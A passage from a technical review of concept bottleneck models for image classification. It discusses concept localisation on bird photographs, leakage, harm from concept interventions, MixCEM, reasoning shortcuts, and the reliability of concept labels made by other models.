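| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A point chosen at random would be that close about 7% of the time, so the model trained on class-level labels found the tail less often than chance. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that it uses the head as a proxy for the body, wings and tail. The head is highly distinctive of the species, and under class-level labels the species determines every concept. The percentages show only that the patches are in the wrong place, but the example patches in the audit are often on the head, even for concepts unrelated to it.

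Image-level labels weakened this tendency but did not produce reliable localisation. In a stricter test, the researchers compared pairs of concepts that had the same description but different parts. "Black wing" and "black tail" would be such a pair. The patch was closer to the correct part 56.9% of the time with image-level labels and 51.9% with class-level labels, compared with 50% by chance.

Earlier studies had found similar problems in ordinary CBMs. In these models, a concept value can depend on the whole image rather than a single patch, so researchers used saliency maps to estimate how much each pixel influences it. In the maps that Margeloiu and colleagues published in 2021, "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird and "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. This happened in independently trained models as well as joint ones, so training on the species labels can't be the only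 cause. But the evidence is a set of selected examples, and the researchers suspected that saliency methods might not suit concept predictors. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found relevance spread over the whole bird, most often with a strong peak at the eyes, which fits the audit's finding about heads.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned such maps into a localisation score in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They drew a box 90 pixels wide around the most influential point for a concept and checked whether it contained the recorded position of the body part the concept describes. For standard CBMs built on eight different networks, the box contained the part in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases, although the models' species accuracy was 77% to 82%. If the images were 224 pixels wide, a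 randomly placed box would contain the part roughly 16% of the time. The model with the highest species accuracy had the lowest localisation score.

Huang and colleagues also built a CBM that compares image regions with learned examples of bird parts, and added training objectives that keep its features aligned with the image. These objectives raised the localisation score from 30–47% to 42–71%, depending on the network, while concept accuracy stayed similar. Blacking out the relevant parts reduced concept accuracy much more in the model trained with these objectives than in the one trained without them. Two models can therefore have similar concept accuracy but rely on different parts of the image. The comparison with standard CBMs is less certain, because they used a general saliency method for the standard models and built-in maps for the new one.

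Covering parts of the image avoids the problem of interpreting saliency maps. Huang and colleagues removed the bird's head from one photograph, and a standard CBM's probability for "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. Saralajew and colleagues measured this effect systematically by blurring the part described by each concept present in the image.

Blurring the relevant part lowered the CEM's average concept value by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for an unrelated part and 0.017 for a random area. This matches what Raman and colleagues found when they used black patches on a CEM, but the newer test used blurring, which is less unnatural, and left out absent concepts. Blurring the relevant part also changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Because the concept values hardly changed, a person inspecting them would not find out why the predicted species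 had changed.

BagNet-33 was more sensitive to blurring. Its scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 when the relevant part was blurred and by 0.284 when an unrelated part was. Blurring the relevant part lowered scores by 0.755 for concepts about the head, but by only 0.135 for concepts about other parts.

### When an oracle corrects every concept

The labels also affect how to interpret experiments in which an oracle corrects a CBM's concepts. Most such experiments on CUB use the class-level labels as the "true" values, so correcting every concept gives the label predictor a combination of values that belongs to only one species. The label predictor then needs only to have learned which combination goes with which species, and its answer doesn't depend on the photograph or on what the concept predictor originally output.

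This is an inference from how the labels work, because Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions. It fits the results of Shin and colleagues, who reduced the species error to 0% by using an oracle to correct every concept. On SkinCon, a collection of skin-disease images with concept labels from medical experts, about 29% of the answers were still wrong after every concept was corrected.

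Partial corrections also give the model information about the species. Eight yes-or-no values could in principle distinguish 200 species, since $2^8 = 256$, and the oracle can supply 112 such values. An early rise in accuracy is still some evidence about the model, because the label predictor has to combine a few true values with many predicted ones. But it doesn't show that the model's "striped chest" concept represented stripes before the correction.

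A person looking at a photograph can't supply class-level labels without knowing the species. If they enter what they see, their values will resemble the image-level labels, from which the audit's best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds. The CBM trained on class-level labels identified 72.6% without any help. Overwriting all 112 values with what is visible could therefore make the model less accurate. Nobody in these studies tested this directly, however, and an expert would make fewer mistakes than a crowdworker. Shin and colleagues describe the problem for the unusual black terns, whose underparts are white. The model gives the right species when the underparts are set to black, but can give a wrong one when they are set to white.

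Koh and colleagues more cautiously set the values of hidden parts to "absent", so their oracle did not always supply the full combination for the species. They still called their results optimistic, because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. Setting hidden parts to "absent" also causes errors. When Shin and colleagues did this for photographs on which the model had predicted every concept correctly, the species error rose to more than seven times its original level.

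The audit covers only CUB, so its percentages may not apply to other datasets. The lookup argument applies to any dataset in which all images of a class share the same concept labels. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* uses another such dataset, in which each of 50 animal species has fixed values for 85 attributes. The knee X-rays are different because radiologists labelled each image separately. Two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different findings, so a model that knew only the grade could not look up the right findings for every knee.

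## If concepts are predicted accurately, do corrections help?

A correction can make the answer worse even if no concept depends on a proxy. Overwriting a concept's value removes any extra information that leaked into it, which the answer may have depended on. Even without leakage, correcting only some of the wrong values can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Fur, tails and leakage

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain leakage with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values are the same for the two species. But the concept predictor passes probabilities to the label predictor, and it may give cats a slightly higher value for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse. The label predictor can then recognise the species by comparing the two values.

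Suppose, using invented numbers, that the label predictor calculates 100 × (fur − tail) and predicts "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

| | Fur | Tail | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, as predicted | 0.97 | 0.94 | +3 | Cat |
| Dog, as predicted | 0.94 | 0.97 | −3 | Dog |
| Dog, "fur" set to 1 | 1 | 0.97 | +3 | Cat |
| Dog, both set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Undecided |

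Every predicted value correctly rounds to 1, so concept accuracy is 100%, and task accuracy is also 100%. A user then sees the dog's fur and sets "fur" to 1. This is correct, but it changes the answer to "cat", because the label predictor outputs "cat" when the value for fur is higher than the value for tail. Setting "tail" to 1 as well makes the two values equal, so the model can only pick a label at random. Confirming a correct concept prediction can therefore change the answer when values are soft, but not when they are hard.

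Joint training encourages such a code because it raises the concept loss only slightly. If the concept predictor gives every animal 0.97 for both concepts, the concept loss (the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities) is about 0.061 per image. Lowering one of the values to 0.94 raises it to about 0.092. The task loss then falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss between two species, to about 0.049 if a score of 3 stands for a probability of 95%. This fall is about twenty times as large as the rise in the concept loss, so the code lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 20.

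Sequential training does not reward the concept predictor for encoding extra information in its probabilities, but the label predictor can still use any differences between cats and dogs that appear in them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that soft values project the image data onto a few directions, which preserves some of its structure. In its example, concepts that are uninformative about the answer still lead to high accuracy. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, had already found that learned concept values encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the natural ways of preventing this do not fully work.

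*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label $y$ that the soft values $\hat c$ contain and the hard values $c$ lack:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. If cats and dogs are equally common, the hard values leave one bit of uncertainty and the soft values leave none. The leakage is one bit, which is the entire answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate this leakage about the task from leakage between concepts, where the value for one concept contains extra information about another.

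### Is leakage a defect?

Havasi and colleagues consider it a problem when a concept's predicted value encodes information beyond the concept itself. A person who sees a high value for "fur" can't tell whether the model detected fur or encoded the species, and correcting the value removes whatever it encoded. Restricting values to 0 or 1 prevents this, but a model limited in this way would misclassify half of the animals if its only concepts were "fur" and "tail".

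Havasi and colleagues therefore keep the named concepts hard and add a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no variables without names that the model learns from the data. They also define a completeness score,

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)},$$

which is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts supply. For the cats and dogs it is 0. A user who needs an answer that the named concepts fully explain can have the model average over the values that the side channel usually takes for those concepts. In the example, that answer would be a coin toss again.

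Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) starts from the same problem in his defence of leakage. He argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, so a model that uses no information beyond the named concepts can't be accurate. He trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independent CBM, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed numbers beside its concepts identified 73.3%, with almost the same concept AUC (93.7%, compared with 93.9%). The hybrid model also had a larger area under its intervention curve, which plots task accuracy against the number of concepts corrected.

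The two positions are closer than they sound. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side channel as leakage, but he also wants the information about a named concept kept separate from other information. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $\bar C_i$ be the part of the model's representation that correcting concept $i$ changes, let $R_i$ be the rest of that concept's representation, and let $R$ be all the $R_i$ together. The subscript $-i$ means every concept except $i$.

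$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the remainders contain everything else in the image that helps to predict the label, such as whatever separates cats from dogs. Localisation means that the part a correction changes contributes as much information as the true concept would. Localisation fails if the model also stores that information elsewhere.

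Leaky models do not automatically respond well to corrections. In the tests with 22 concepts, large hybrid CBMs, joint CBMs that pass on raw scores, and CEMs trained without random replacements hardly improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts. He then added an intervention loss to their training, which is the task loss after every concept has its true value:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb E\big[\,L_Y\big(f(g(x)\text{ with all concepts set to } c),\,y\big)\big].$$

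When this loss was weighted strongly, all three kinds of model improved with corrections, including the hybrid model that identified 73.3% of the birds.

He also compared which inputs the label predictors rely on. Of the five most important inputs for each species, the hybrid model shared 4.31 on average with the independent CBM. Two independent CBMs with different random seeds shared 4.45, and a hybrid model trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the independent one. This is good evidence that the label predictor uses the named values, but it doesn't show what those values respond to in the photograph. A "curved beak" value that tracks the species could receive the same weight. The concept AUC doesn't settle this either, because all photographs of a species had the same concept labels.

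His results refute the claim that leakage always spoils corrections, though he accepts that it sometimes does. He also considers the worry about spurious correlations legitimate, but sets it aside because it applies to neural networks in general. Someone correcting a concept that the model predicts from a proxy still faces the problem, even though other networks share it.

### Correcting one concept and leaving the other

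A true correction can also make the label prediction worse without leakage. Suppose the label depends on two concepts, $a$ and $b$, and is positive when $1 + 2a - 2b$ is above zero. The label predictor uses exactly this rule. In one image neither concept is present, but the concept predictor detects both.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0 | +1 | Positive |
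| As predicted | 1 | 1 | +1 | Positive (right) |
| Only $a$ corrected | 0 | 1 | −1 | Negative (wrong) |
| Only $b$ corrected | 1 | 0 | +3 | Positive (right) |
| Both corrected | 0 | 0 | +1 | Positive (right) |

The two mistakes cancelled each other out, so correcting only $a$ left the other mistake with nothing to offset it. Nothing else is wrong with this model. The concept set is complete, the label predictor is exact, and both concepts can be aligned, with each detector responding only to its own concept and making independent errors.

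Corrections can also raise the average error. Suppose each detector is wrong 10% of the time and no image in a collection contains either concept. The answer is wrong when the model detects $b$ but not $a$, which happens on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the images. After a user corrects $a$ on every image, the answer is wrong whenever $b$ is wrong, which is 10% of the time. In a collection where all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, the same correction lowers the error from 9.5% to 5%, so whether it helps on average depends on the images as well as the model.

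### Harm on the way to the last correction

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as the rise in expected task loss. Because a user may check only two concepts out of fifty, they separate endpoint harm, which is measured after every concept has been corrected, from partial harm, which is measured after only some have. In the example, both orders of correction end at the right answer, but correcting $a$ first produces a wrong answer along the way, while correcting $b$ first does not.

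Their theorem on unlimited harm also shows that sufficiency and localisation do not prevent such harm. The construction has one named concept $C$ and one omitted factor $U$, each present half of the time, and a numerical label $Y = C + bU$, with $b$ greater than 1. The model's prediction $\hat C$ is wrong with probability $p$, and the model also stores an unnamed number $Z$, which is 0 if $\hat C$ and $U$ are equal and 1 if they differ. The label predictor recovers $U$ by combining $Z$ with the concept value.

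Take $b = 10$ and an image with $C = 1$ and $U = 0$, so the right answer is 1. The model wrongly predicts $\hat C = 0$. Since $\hat C$ and $U$ are equal, $Z$ is 0. The label predictor correctly recovers $U = 0$, and the answer is 0. A user then corrects the concept to 1. $Z$ is still 0, so the label predictor now wrongly infers $U = 1$, and the answer becomes 11. The correction raises the squared error from 1 to 100.

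Over all images, the expected squared error rises from $p$ to $b^2p$, so the harm grows without limit as $b$ increases. Localisation holds exactly, but sufficiency holds only approximately, because $Z$ lacks some of the information about $U$ (about 0.08 bits out of 1 when $p$ is 1%). The theorem therefore doesn't cover models that meet both conditions exactly.

The construction is less worrying for classification, where the share of wrong answers stays at $p$ because the correction replaces a small error with a large one on the same images. The problem would also show up in the intervention loss during training, since correcting the only concept is already the endpoint. Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-authored the theorem, had written earlier that his conditions could not guarantee helpful corrections on their own because the result also depends on the label predictor, and the theorem makes this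 reservation precise.

Verghese and colleagues used the bird collection's image-level labels to test whether corrections harm trained models. They chose 80 sets of 50 attributes, trained three hybrid CBMs on each set, and corrected the concepts of all three in the same 512 random orders. They measured loss, in nats, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct species. For models trained without an intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 nats on average. For models trained with one, it lowered the loss by 0.0019 nats, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its starting value at least once.

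To prevent this, they added a monotonic objective that penalises every single correction that raises the loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb E\big[\,\max(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S)\,\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the loss on one image with the concepts in $S$ corrected, and $i$ is the next concept. During training they drew $S$ and $i$ at random. They also blocked this penalty from adjusting the concept predictor directly, so that training could not reduce it by making the concept predictions worse. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the largest partial harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 nats, averaged over the 80 sets. Task accuracy was about 78% with or without the two objectives.

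A second experiment used artificial data with five named concepts, so the researchers could test all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders. Without either objective, 84% of the orders were harmful. Adding the monotonic objective to the intervention loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. When the label depended more on concepts missing from the set, the endpoint harm was greater and more orders were harmful, but the largest partial harm didn't grow. On the bird data, all three measures were higher for less complete sets.

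These percentages count an order as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 nats at any point, so even very small rises are included. A rise of 0.0054 nats lowers the probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value, so a probability of 80% would become 79.6%. Changes on single photographs may be larger than the average over the 2,374 test photographs, but the typical effect is tiny. The benefit is also tiny. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts improved the average loss by only 0.0019 nats, so the models with little harm may not respond much to corrections at all.

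### Less harm or less response?

Lai and colleagues designed their audit to answer that question. Because Verghese and colleagues' measure compares averages, improvements on some images can offset damage on others. Lai and colleagues count the two separately. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in loss when someone corrects a given set of concepts on a given image, then

$$\mathcal H = \mathbb E\big[\max(0,\Delta\ell)\big],\qquad \mathcal G = \mathbb E\big[\max(0,-\Delta\ell)\big].$$

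They call $\mathcal H$ harm and $\mathcal G$ useful gain. The average loss after correction is the average loss before it, plus $\mathcal H$, minus $\mathcal G$.

Suppose eight out of ten corrections lower a model's loss by 0.5 and the other two raise it by 0.5. Harm is 0.1, useful gain is 0.4, and corrections lower the loss by 0.3 on average. A model that responds half as strongly to each correction has a harm of 0.05, but corrections lower its loss by only 0.15 on average. A model that ignored corrections would have zero harm.

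A bad starting prediction can also make harm look low when harm is measured as average loss after corrections minus average loss before them. Suppose corrections raise model A's average loss from 0.80 to 0.85 and lower model B's from 1.00 to 0.90. Then A has a harm of +0.05 and B has a harm of −0.10, although A has the lower loss both before and after the corrections.

The audit therefore compares models on identical corrections and, where possible, from the same starting prediction. Lai and colleagues applied it to three collections of breast-ultrasound images (BUSI, BUS-BRA and a private one), using CEMs that classify a lump as benign or malignant from six descriptions, such as its shape and margin. They compared two training methods, one that minimised the average loss over the possible sets of corrections and one that minimised the largest loss. They trained models with both methods on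 every combination of the collections and tested each on all three, which gave 21 comparisons. They started both models from the average-loss model's uncorrected prediction and tried all 62 ways of correcting some but not all of the six descriptions.

Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced useful gain by more, so the loss after correction was higher every time. The table shows the three comparisons in which the training and test images all came from one collection.

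| Collection | Harm removed (nats) | Useful gain lost (nats) | Rise in loss after correction (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private images | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
| BUSI | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0340 |

In one benign case, correcting the shape or the margin lowered the loss about half as much with worst-case training as with average-loss training. Only correcting the calcifications was harmful, and it did the same damage with both methods. Choosing the training method with the lower harm instead of the one with the lower loss gave a model that turned fewer wrong diagnoses into right ones. After two corrections per case, the difference was 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points of all cases.

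The 21 comparisons share images and models, so the result of 21 out of 21 is weaker evidence than it seems. The models also predicted the concepts poorly. On BUS-BRA, always choosing the most common value would have been more accurate for every description. The net harm from worst-case training appeared only where concept predictions were poor, so it might not occur in models with high concept accuracy. On a separate set of 146 cases, the loss was again higher, by 0.0083 nats, but the uncertainty interval included zero. In one BUS-BRA comparison, the result reversed when both models started from the worst-case model's prediction instead.

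The bird experiments test Verghese and colleagues' monotonic objective. Lai and colleagues rebuilt the 80 concept sets and found that the objective reduced harmful orders by 39.5 percentage points, close to the original 39.9. But it also raised the loss in all 80 sets, before any correction, after some corrections and after all of them. The loss rose by about 0.011 nats, or 0.005 after they adjusted each model's overall confidence. Accuracy hardly changed, which may be why the original experiment did not reveal the higher loss.

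A worse start accounts for the lower harm in these models. The largest partial harm fell by 0.0042 nats, and before the confidence adjustment that figure breaks down into

$$\underbrace{+0.0069}_{\text{higher loss after correction}} - \underbrace{0.0111}_{\text{higher loss before correction}} = -0.0042.$$

The corrected predictions were worse with the monotonic objective, but the uncorrected ones were worse still, so the difference between them shrank. After the confidence adjustment, the corrected predictions at these points were about equally good with and without the monotonic objective.

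To examine only how the model responds to corrections, the researchers fixed the starting prediction and trained only the weights that translate a correction into a change in the answer. The monotonic objective reduced the harm from single corrections to 8.5% of its former level and the useful gain to 9.3%. It had mostly made the model's responses smaller. When the researchers scaled the responses with and without the objective to the same harm on one set of images, the average harm, gain and loss on new images agreed within 0.0005 nats.

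The same scaling worked on the fully trained models. Multiplying the effect of every correction by a constant, typically about 0.13, gave a model without the monotonic objective the same largest partial harm as a model with it. The scaled model also had a lower loss before, during and after the corrections. The monotonic objective's one remaining advantage was that average loss rose at some point in 45% of the correction orders, compared with 61% for the scaled model.

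Lai and colleagues suggest a reason for the lost gain. The monotonic objective penalises a correction for each image whose loss it raises, even if it lowers the average loss over all images. After training with this objective, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training images came from such corrections. Reducing the penalty further would mean weakening corrections that help on average. Smaller weights on the objective avoided most of the drawbacks but reduced harm less. Weights of 1 and 3 achieved 10% and 28% of the harm reduction at the original weight of 100, without raising the loss after partial corrections.

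Harm is still a useful measure because it shows whether corrections sometimes backfire, which an average improvement can hide. But when harm falls, a developer also needs the useful gain and the loss before and after correction to tell whether the corrections have improved.

### When the photographs change

Corrections should be most useful on inputs unlike the training images, because the model makes more mistakes on them and a person may still recognise the concepts. For instance, an expert can often read a noisy X-ray. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* tests this by adding random black and white pixels to test images and then correcting the concepts.

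As an ordinary CBM receives more corrections, its accuracy on noisy photographs approaches its accuracy on clean ones. The two are equal when every concept is correct, because the label predictor then receives the same constants whatever the photograph looks like. But the vector that a CEM inserts for a noisy photograph can be unlike any that the label predictor received in training, and the CEM's accuracy stays well below its level for clean photographs even after every concept has been corrected. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

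Removing the leakage would bring back the problem of incomplete concept sets. With a random quarter of the bird concepts, the ordinary CBM identified 56.5% of the birds in clean photographs and the CEM 74.4%. The researchers therefore propose MixCEM, which adds a variable amount of image-specific information to a fixed vector for each concept:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

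Here $\bar c_i^{+}$ and $\bar c_i^{-}$ are the same for every image, $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ is computed from the image, and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At a predicted probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is 1 bit and the image-specific part disappears, while at 0.99 about 92% of it remains. The design relies on the finding that concept predictions were more uncertain on noisy images.

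On noisy images, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the CEM's, with the largest gap on a collection of animal photographs with few concepts. But corrections did not always restore MixCEM's accuracy to its level on clean images. Before any correction, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced accuracy on the bird images with a quarter of the concepts from about 74% to 30% for MixCEM and 24% for the CEM.

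The researchers also used Koh and colleagues' bird photographs with changed backgrounds. When the concept set was incomplete and every available concept was corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 percentage points more accurate on the new backgrounds than a CEM trained specifically to respond to corrections. A misleading background can therefore still affect a leaky model's answer after the user has corrected every available concept. MixCEM's safeguard depends on predictions being uncertain, but a concept predictor that follows a proxy can be confident and wrong, in which case most of the image-specific information still reaches the label predictor.

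### What a rising intervention curve shows

Most evidence that corrections work comes from intervention curves. A rising curve is direct evidence that corrections are useful, because it shows that the label predictor uses the values people enter and that true values improve its answers on average for the images, labels and orders of correction tested.

The steepness of a curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a random number generator replaces the concept predictor in an independently trained CBM with a complete concept set. Correcting concepts then raises task accuracy from near chance to the same final level as with the original predictor. This rise is larger than with a good concept predictor because the random numbers leave more to correct. A perfect concept predictor would produce a flat curve.

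*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* proposes that a corrected model should do at least as well as a classifier that receives only the corrected concepts, since the model also has the image. The classifier's accuracy rises with each concept too, so a model whose accuracy rises steeply with corrections can still fall below it. Such a model would give better answers if it ignored the image. On noisy images, MixCEM was the only model designed for incomplete concept sets that usually met this standard.

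A model can pass this test without having learned what its concept names mean. MixCEM still responded strongly to corrections with the weight on its concept loss set to zero, as long as training rewarded right answers from the fixed vectors and the true concept values. The network in which Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 neurons to concepts also improved with corrections, although it was never trained to predict those concepts. In both cases, training taught the label predictor how to use true concept values that someone else supplied.

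The early part of a curve also depends on uncorrected values, which can contribute to a right answer by tracking the species instead of the concepts they are named after.

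## What changes when concept labels are scarce, machine-made or fitted after training?

Most of the models discussed so far learned from concept labels that people had made for every training image or every class. These labels take a lot of work, because each additional concept requires another judgement about each image. Some developers therefore label only a few images or none. Others use another model to produce the labels, or look for the concepts inside a trained network. In all these cases, concept accuracy is weaker evidence that a concept means what its name suggests.

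### Several meanings for the same answers

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that a CBM trained without concept labels can predict the task labels correctly without learning sensible concepts. In the paper's main example, a model receives images of two handwritten digits and has to decide whether their sum is odd. The model already has the rule for adding the digits and only has to learn to read them. It can get every answer right by reading the digits correctly, but also by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1.

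A model uses a reasoning shortcut when it reaches the right answers through wrong concepts. In a driving task, it may confuse pedestrians with red lights and still answer correctly, because the car has to stop for both.

A CBM usually has to learn its label predictor too, which allows more shortcuts. Suppose the training pairs never combine an even first digit with an odd second one. The model can then record only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but −1 instead of 1 for the missing combination.

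Bortolotti and colleagues count the shortcuts that a task allows. They describe a model by a map $\alpha$ from the true concepts to the learned ones and a map $\beta$ from the learned concepts to the label. If $\beta^*$ is the true rule and $g$ is a combination of true concept values, the number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbf 1\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big] \;-\; N,$$

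where $N$ is the number of models with the intended meaning. In those models, the learned concepts match the true ones except for their order and the names of their values, and $\beta$ undoes these differences. The formula assumes that each image determines its true concepts and that these determine the label. It counts only maps that give one definite output for each input.

An invented bird species has either a striped chest or a crest, but never both, while other birds have both or neither. The map $\alpha$ can send each of the four combinations of these two concepts to any of four learned combinations, and $\beta$ can give each learned combination either label, so there are $4^4 \times 2^4 = 4{,}096$ possible models. Of these, 168 label every bird correctly, but only 8 use concepts with the intended meaning. The other 160 are shortcuts, even though every combination occurs in the training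 data.

A few concept labels reduce this number, but the model can still misread combinations of concepts that the labelled examples don't include. Suppose none of the photographs with concept labels shows a bird with both stripes and a crest. The model can then get every labelled concept right and still represent a bird with both properties as a bird with neither. The task labels don't reveal the mistake, because birds with both properties and birds with neither are all labelled as other species.

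| Bird with stripes and a crest | Stripes | Crest | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0 | 0 | Other species (right) |
| Only stripes corrected | 1 | 0 | Target species (wrong) |
| Both corrected | 1 | 1 | Could be either |

The last answer is uncertain because the label predictor never received this combination in training. Concept accuracy is 100% on held-out photographs with the same three combinations, because none of them shows the combination that would reveal the problem. In this idealised setting, one labelled bird of each combination would rule out every shortcut.

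Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that, under suitable assumptions, the count determines whether models with probabilistic concepts can have shortcuts. If the count is zero, a model that fits the task perfectly must have the intended concepts and label predictor. In their experiments, shortcuts severely affected both ordinary CBMs and models that include logical rules, and popular remedies often failed when the model also had to learn the rule. The learned label predictors also tended to be much simpler than the true rule, which led to errors on unfamiliar combinations.

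### Labels made by another model

A vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, can label far more images than people can. CLIP, a widely used example from OpenAI, converts an image and a phrase such as "striped chest" into two vectors, and the similarity between them is the concept's score. Other systems search the image for the concept and return a yes-or-no label, often with a box around it. The developer then trains a CBM on these scores or labels.

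If the same system also labels the validation set, concept accuracy measures agreement with that system. Suppose a concept predictor agrees with the machine's yes-or-no labels on 95% of images, and those labels agree with a person on 80%. The predictor then agrees with the person on 75% to 85% of images, although its reported accuracy is 95%. A network can average out random labelling errors during training, but it can learn systematic ones. If the system labels every sparrow's chest as striped, the same error appears in the training, validation and test sets.

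*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares machine-made labels with human ones, using three CBM designs and three datasets. All the models used concepts that already had human labels, so a poor choice of concepts could not explain the results. On some tasks, the machine-made labels differed considerably from the human ones, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The models often predicted the right task label from poor concepts. A model might wrongly detect a necktie and use it to classify a celebrity as male. Concept accuracy did not correlate strongly with other measures of concept quality, such as whether each learned value contained information about only one true concept.

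The labels in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* show how such errors arise. A language model first listed concepts for each class, including things commonly seen around it. An object detector then searched each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. The method labeled every other concept "absent" without checking.

People later checked 453 image-concept pairs from this project and found that 90.7% of the sampled "present" labels were right. The sample also included concepts that had a high predicted value but were not on the image's list, and 72.9% of these were visible in the image. A score based on the machine's labels would count these correct predictions as mistakes, so the researchers recommend treating unchecked concepts as unknown.

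The detector also had trouble with actions and relations. The researchers tested it on 236 pairs of phrases that named the same objects, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". It accepted 99.6% of the true phrases and 97.0% of the false ones. It scored the true phrase higher in only 53.8% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A concept predictor could match such labels almost perfectly just by detecting a dog and a frisbee. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, ranked 82.6% of the pairs correctly, although it had helped to write the phrases.

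### Correcting machine-made concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues tested how such concepts respond to corrections. They generated drawings of two types of fictional robot, which differ in body parts such as the head, feet and knees. Because they wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, they knew which concepts mattered. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly.

They compared five sets of concepts. The "oracle" set contained seven concepts from the rule, including whether the feet were pointy or flat. The "discovered" set imitated what people might list after seeing only some of the robots, and replaced the general foot concept with the six specific foot shapes in the training data. The other three sets were automated: the discovered concepts with labels from CLIP, concepts written by a language model, and single words ranked by CLIP. The table shows the accuracy of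 a CBM before any correction and after an oracle corrected every concept for the robots whose predicted type was most likely to change.

| Concept set | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

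With discovered concepts, corrections helped, but the CBM remained less accurate than the ordinary network. About 40% of the test robots had a foot shape not found in the training data. All six foot concepts were correctly "absent" for these robots, so the concepts didn't show whether the feet were pointy. After all corrections, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Perfect concept accuracy would not have solved this problem, because none of the concepts captured the missing information.

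With automated concepts, replacing the model's predicted concept values with the true ones made its answers less accurate. To find out why, the researchers repeated the interventions using the model's own predictions, rounded to "present" or "absent". Accuracy still fell, even though rounding changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse.

| Concept set | Change with the model's own rounded values | Change with true values |
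|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

These changes are in percentage points and cover only the robots on which the researchers intervened, averaged over different numbers of corrections. They suggest that most of the damage came from leakage, since rounding removed information that the label predictor had relied on. But with CLIP's labels, true values did even more damage than the model's own values. That would be expected if the model had learned something other than what the concept names mean, although the experiment doesn't establish that it had.

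The comparison is weakened by a second difference between the sets, because the researchers replaced the standard CBM with a "label-free" CBM, designed for machine-made labels, on the automated ones. But they also tested three other designs on every set. In one, the energy-based CBM, true corrections raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average with the discovered concepts and lowered it by 16.3 points when CLIP had labelled the same concepts. CEMs hardly changed with CLIP's labels, largely because the procedure selected only about 5% of robots for correction.

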